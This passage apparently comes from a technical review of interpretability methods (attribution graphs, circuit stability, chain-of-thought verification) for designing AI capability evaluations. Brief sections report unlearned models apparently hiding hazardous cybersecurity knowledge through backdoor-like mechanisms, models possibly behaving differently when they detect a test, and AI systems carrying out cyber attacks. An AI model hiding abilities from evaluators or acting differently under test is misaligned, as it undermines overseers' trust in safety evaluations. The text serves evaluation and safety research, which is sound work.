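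A researcher can check an old transcoder by building attribution graphs for the same prompts in the base and tuned models and comparing the replacement scores. A large drop means that the old features capture less of the tuned model's computation. A similar score suggests that the old features still work but doesn't prove it, since they may fire on new concepts that they don't describe well. A better test is to suppress a feature in the tuned model and see whether the output changes as expected.

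### When the old circuit is a reasonable first guess

A circuit is most likely to survive fine-tuning when the base model already did the task well and was then tuned on something else. Vicuna-7B, a model tuned on conversations, kept 97% of its entity-tracking accuracy using only the heads in the base model's circuit. Factual-recall circuits are also fairly likely to survive, because they changed least in *Navigating by Old Maps*, especially in the MLP blocks. So are circuits in models whose updates train few parameters, although the IA3 result that supports this comes from tasks the model was still learning.

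When the tuning data improve a task indirectly, as arithmetic did for entity tracking, the old circuit is a useful starting point but probably incomplete. The middle and later layers are the first place to look for additions. If the developer tuned the model on a task the base model failed at, there was no working mechanism to carry over, so the analyst should search again. Until there is better evidence, a new search is also sensible after reinforcement learning or safety training aimed at the behaviour being studied.

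An analyst can easily check any of these guesses by comparing how faithful the old circuit and a new circuit of the same size are to the tuned model. If the two are similarly faithful, the old circuit still gives a usable account of the behaviour, even if the new one has different edges.

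## Using attribution paths to design capability evaluations

An evaluator could use attribution paths to choose test items, predict performance on untested inputs, decide which tests to rerun after a model update, and distinguish abilities the model lacks from those it has but didn't show. Each use needs a different kind of stability, and only choosing test items can tolerate much error in the paths.

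### Choosing items that cover each path

A benchmark that uses only one kind of sentence may test only one of a model's ways of doing a task. GPT-2 small's agreement circuits, for example, fell into two groups by template, with hardly any overlap. An evaluator who knows about the groups can include items from both.

Evaluation design requires the groups to reappear when the evaluator draws new prompts, but the individual edges don't have to. It is fine if paths change with the wording, because the evaluator is looking for those changes. The evidence for such groups is good in GPT-2 small but weaker in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Mistakes do little harm as long as the evaluator only adds items. If two groups do the same computation, as in the transfer tests on common and rare words, the benchmark contains some redundant questions. Removing items because they seem to share a path is much riskier.

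*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a model's internals to write test items that the model should find hard. In its example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine article. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine article could then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and sentences like those in the training data can't show which. If the evaluator finds that the model's features for profession and gender are entangled, sentences about female doctors are an obvious test, even if nobody had thought to look for this bias.

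This is a thought experiment, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that current methods are far from supporting it. They ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention patterns, and find that none meets all three standards. They don't rate circuits, but most of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues tested scored below the proposed reproducibility threshold of 0.8.

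### Predicting performance on untested inputs

Predicting performance on new inputs is the most demanding use of attribution paths, because the model has to use the same path on those inputs and the path has to determine whether the answer is right. A model can use the same path on every input and still get some wrong, just as a student can use the correct method for long division on every problem and still make mistakes on those with many digits.

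In its own results, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges a further limitation of attribution graphs. A graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that relates them. If a node contributed 3.0 to a later one, the graph may not show whether doubling the first node's activity would double the contribution or leave it unchanged. An evaluator needs that function to predict what the model would do on a different input.

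### Sun's test of circuit stability

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) most directly tests the link between stable circuits and general ability. Sun reasons that a model with a general procedure should use it on every version of a task, while a model that learns a separate procedure for each input length will eventually fail at some length because its capacity is finite.

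Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as addition problems with different numbers of digits, and gives every edge a score on each subtask instead of choosing which edges to keep:

c(e) = average of [L(model with edge e ablated) − L(intact model)]

where L measures performance on a prompt. Sun calls this set of scores a soft circuit. To compare subtasks s and s′, Sun ranks all the edges by score and calculates the rank correlation K(s, s′), which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if K is at least α. The model is ε-circuit stable if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers,

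average of K(s, s′) > ε

with the two subtasks drawn at random according to how common they are.

Suppose a task has three equally common subtasks with pairwise correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.6. Read literally, though, the definition also allows the same subtask to be drawn twice. This happens a third of the time and counts as a correlation of 1, so the stability is 0.73. A task divided into fewer subtasks will therefore look more stable. The rank correlation also gives the order of thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of the important ones.

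The first case study was addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges by Sun's count. The two numbers each had one to eight digits, which made 64 subtasks. At α = 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five groups:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has one digit

The number of groups depends heavily on α. There was only one at 0.4, and 80% of the groups appeared as α rose from 0.58 to 0.79. However, a plot of the soft circuits that doesn't use α showed the same five clusters.

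Sun then measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a should do as well on a two-digit number plus a seven-digit one as on the reverse. The circuits for these two cases were in different groups, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy was usually higher when the longer number came first. It also dropped steeply between subtasks in different groups, such as from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit and a seven-digit number. Within a group, it declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

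That smooth decline is a problem for prediction, because it means a model can use much the same circuit on longer numbers and get more of them wrong. Sun accounts for it by supposing that the model reuses single-digit addition, so that small errors compound, and fits the curve

accuracy = b − c · 0.95^(ax)

where x is the total number of digits, 0.95 is roughly the accuracy on single-digit sums, and a, b and c are fitted. The fit is excellent (R² above 0.99), but it doesn't test the explanation. Because a is free, 0.95^a can be any positive number, so the curve is an ordinary exponential and would fit just as well with 0.5 in place of 0.95. It also has three free parameters for about eight points.

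The second case study used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, to evaluate expressions such as "not (True and False)". Sun compared expressions with and without parentheses:

| Operators | Can parentheses change the right answer? | Did the circuits differ? | Effect of adding parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | No | Yes | Accuracy fell by 40%, and the model tended to reverse its answer |
| not, and | Yes | Yes | Accuracy stayed fairly stable |
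| not, and, or | Yes | Yes | Accuracy stayed fairly stable |

The circuits differed in all three rows, but only the difference in the first row was associated with failure. Sun's explanation is that a competent solver should ignore parentheses in the first case and respond to them in the other two. This is reasonable, but it means that evaluators can't predict anything from a difference between circuits until they have decided how the task should be done. For abilities such as persuasion or finding software vulnerabilities, nobody knows how many procedures a competent model should have.

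In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Accuracy and circuit stability both rose significantly when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering (a chain of thought). But Sun made the five subtasks by splitting the dataset at random, and acknowledges that this in effect measures how much the soft circuit varies between samples. That makes it closer to a resampling baseline than to a test of generalisation. Longer responses also contain more tokens to average over, which alone could make the scores steadier.

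In all three studies, Sun measured the circuits and the accuracy on the same subtasks, then used the circuits to explain the accuracy after the fact. Testing whether circuits can predict accuracy would require holding out some subtasks, recording a predicted accuracy for each, and only then running the model on them. It would also require a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that accuracy on seven-digit numbers will be a little lower than on six-digit ones. Sun describes the case studies as preliminary and limited in the tasks and models they cover.

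### Detecting mistakes in a chain of thought

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did test their method on data they had not trained it on. They wanted to find wrong steps in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their procedure, called CRV (circuit-based reasoning verification), has four stages:

1. Replace every MLP block with a transcoder.
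2. Build an attribution graph for each reasoning step.
3. Reduce the graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they fire and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

The steps came from logical expressions, multi-step arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program checked steps of the first two kinds. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand.

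The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the best result from simpler methods, such as checking how confident the model was.

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best simpler method |
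|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

The classifier beat every simpler method within its own domain, but in five of the six transfers to another domain it did worse than the best simpler method, and twice it did worse than guessing. Training on all three domains restored the scores for arithmetic and GSM8K, but not for logic. This shows that one classifier can learn several kinds of error. Since the training data included every domain in the test, though, the result is not evidence that the classifier would work on a fourth.

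Even within a domain, the classifier raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps.

The signal also depends less on the paths than the method's name suggests. When Zhao and colleagues left out measures of the graph's shape, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out how strongly the features fired and influenced the output lowered it to 88.3. The measures overlap enough that no one group is essential, but the connections seem to matter least.

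Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct the model's mistakes. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. They used the graph to identify a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model continued with 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are only two hand-picked cases, but they suggest that some of these features help cause the errors.

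CRV detects mistakes on inputs the model has already processed, so an evaluator still has to test the model on those inputs. It could help grade answers that nobody can easily check, but the evaluator would need labelled mistakes from the same domain. Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for practical use.

### A prediction made in advance

Better evidence that internal signs can predict behaviour comes from much smaller models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers of one to three layers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which Li and colleagues kept out of training.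 Every model was at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, so an ordinary test could not show which rule each had learned.

They then looked at attention on familiar strings only. In some models, a head singled out the points where more parentheses had closed than opened. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the unseen strings. Similar signs were also predictive for 79 language models that turned statements into questions.

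Two common types of attention head were associated with the nesting rule. Forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly made models with one type follow the rule less well, as expected if those heads implemented it. Surprisingly, it made models with the other type follow the rule better, so those heads had been interfering with it. The change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, and its effects on familiar and unseen strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

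This result weakens the case for using circuits in this way, since patching on familiar prompts may identify the wrong components for unfamiliar ones. It gives more support to simpler signs, which may be informative even if they play no direct part in the computation. However, Li and colleagues could learn what the signs meant only because they had many similar models whose behaviour on unseen strings they could check, whereas an evaluator usually has one model. Causal evidence may still be useful in larger models. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which features that caused the right answer on familiar data predicted errors on unfamiliar data better than other features did.

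### Deciding which tests to rerun

To decide which tests to skip after a model update, an evaluator needs attribution paths that change whenever the behaviour changes. Ideally they would change only then, but missing a change in behaviour is worse than running an unnecessary test.

The evidence doesn't support using changes in attribution paths as a reliable sign of changes in capability. In Pythia, heads swapped roles while the model stayed good at the task, and during fine-tuning the edges changed much more than the components did. An evaluation that treated such changes as warnings would raise many false alarms. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found create the opposite risk, because an evaluator who checked only the original computation underneath would have missed the change.

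Checking an old circuit before rerunning a capability test also saves little when the test is short. Measuring the circuit's faithfulness to the updated model requires running that model on the test prompts, which already produces its answers. An EAP-IG search on the same prompts takes several times as much compute. Checking the circuit could save a meaningful amount only for expensive tests, such as long tasks that people have to grade. For those, a drop in the old circuit's faithfulness on prompts that take little compute is a sensible reason to run a test sooner, but faithfulness results shouldn't be used to skip any test.

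### A missing ability or one not shown

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but didn't use it. To tell which from the model's internals, the evaluator needs a reference condition or an earlier version in which the model does show the ability. The attribution path found there must still be recognisable where the ability doesn't appear.

Fine-tuned models provide some evidence that this can work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the methods that generalised best seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that a trigger switches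 on. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge would be misleading for a model that still has the knowledge.

The comparison requires the original model. If no version has ever shown a dangerous ability, patching has no behaviour to trace, and failing to find a path is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. If the evaluator finds an intact path, they should next try to elicit the ability with better prompts or a little further training. Further training could also teach the ability from scratch, so the evaluator should check how much the same training helps a model that never had it.

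### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to test addition using three templates. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- Template A: "347 + 268 ="
- Template B: "What is 347 plus 268? Answer:"
- Template C: "Mia had 347 stamps and bought 268 more. Her total is"

The evaluator draws five sets of 200 three-digit problems for each of templates A, B and C, and finds a circuit of the same size for each set. Circuits from the same template have an average Jaccard index of 0.70. The index is 0.66 between circuits from A and B, and 0.30 between circuits from C and those from either A or B. Because 0.70 is below the 0.8 threshold, the evaluator shouldn't rely on particular edges. But A and B differ hardly more than samples from the same template do, while C is clearly separate, so A and B form one group and C another.

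**Transfer tests.** Next, the evaluator runs the circuits on new three-digit problems from every template, corrupting all the edges outside each circuit:

| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit from A | 88% | 86% | 41% |
| Circuit from C | 85% | 84% | 87% |
| Full model | 96% | 95% | 90% |

C's circuit works on all three templates, but A's circuit fails on C. Repeated searches on C differ by only 3 points, and enlarging A's circuit raises its score on C to only 45%. A's circuit probably fails because the stories need an extra step, such as finding the numbers in the text. The evaluator also runs both circuits on an unrelated task, subject-verb agreement, as a control.

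The evaluator assigns 300 of the 600 problems to template C and 150 each to A and B, instead of 200 to each. If the model solves about 90% of the C problems, the 95% margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 200 problems. Each template gets the same mix of problems with and without carrying, and the numbers now have up to six digits.

Before running the test, the evaluator writes down that A and B should score similarly because they share a circuit. A scores 94% and B scores 80%. This gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The prediction may have failed because the circuits came from three-digit problems and something else goes wrong on longer numbers in template B. The evaluator reports 80% for B. If the evaluator had dropped B as a duplicate of A, nobody would have noticed the weakness.

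After an update, the evaluator runs 50 problems per template on the new model. This would almost always reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 75%, but it could easily miss a fall to 90%. The evaluator also compares the old circuits with new ones of the same size. If either check shows a change larger than the difference between repeated searches or samples, the evaluator reruns the whole test. If neither does, the evaluator should still run all 600 problems before making a decision that depends on the score, since this takes very little time for addition.

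The circuits affected which questions the evaluator asked and how many, but the scores came from the model's answers. A circuit that matches the model well on average can still answer a particular prompt differently, so its score can't replace the model's.

### From small models to frontier agents

Apart from the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and usually from a single token of output. Evaluations of the most capable systems increasingly test agents that work on a task for hours, use software tools and write many thousands of tokens.

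Longer outputs cause problems that a faster search wouldn't solve. For answers of several digits, Sun added up an edge's effect on each digit, assuming that the model had already written the earlier digits correctly. Sun also describes a way to measure the effect on the whole answer at once, but the computation required grows quickly with length. For an agent, assuming a correct beginning would hide whether it recovers from its own mistakes, which is one of the main things an evaluator wants to know. It is also hard to define a corrupted prompt for a task such as fixing a bug in a large program. Finally, if a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may take a different path in each.

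In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the current form of attribution graphs, used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's chain of thought may reveal less than it used to. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber attacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is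 going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

Evaluators may get usable monitors for frontier models well before usable circuits, because a monitor reads the model's internal activity on the current input and doesn't need the same path to recur on every prompt. But its readings must still mean the same thing in a new domain and after an update, and readings from CRV's classifier didn't keep the same meaning across just three kinds of problem.
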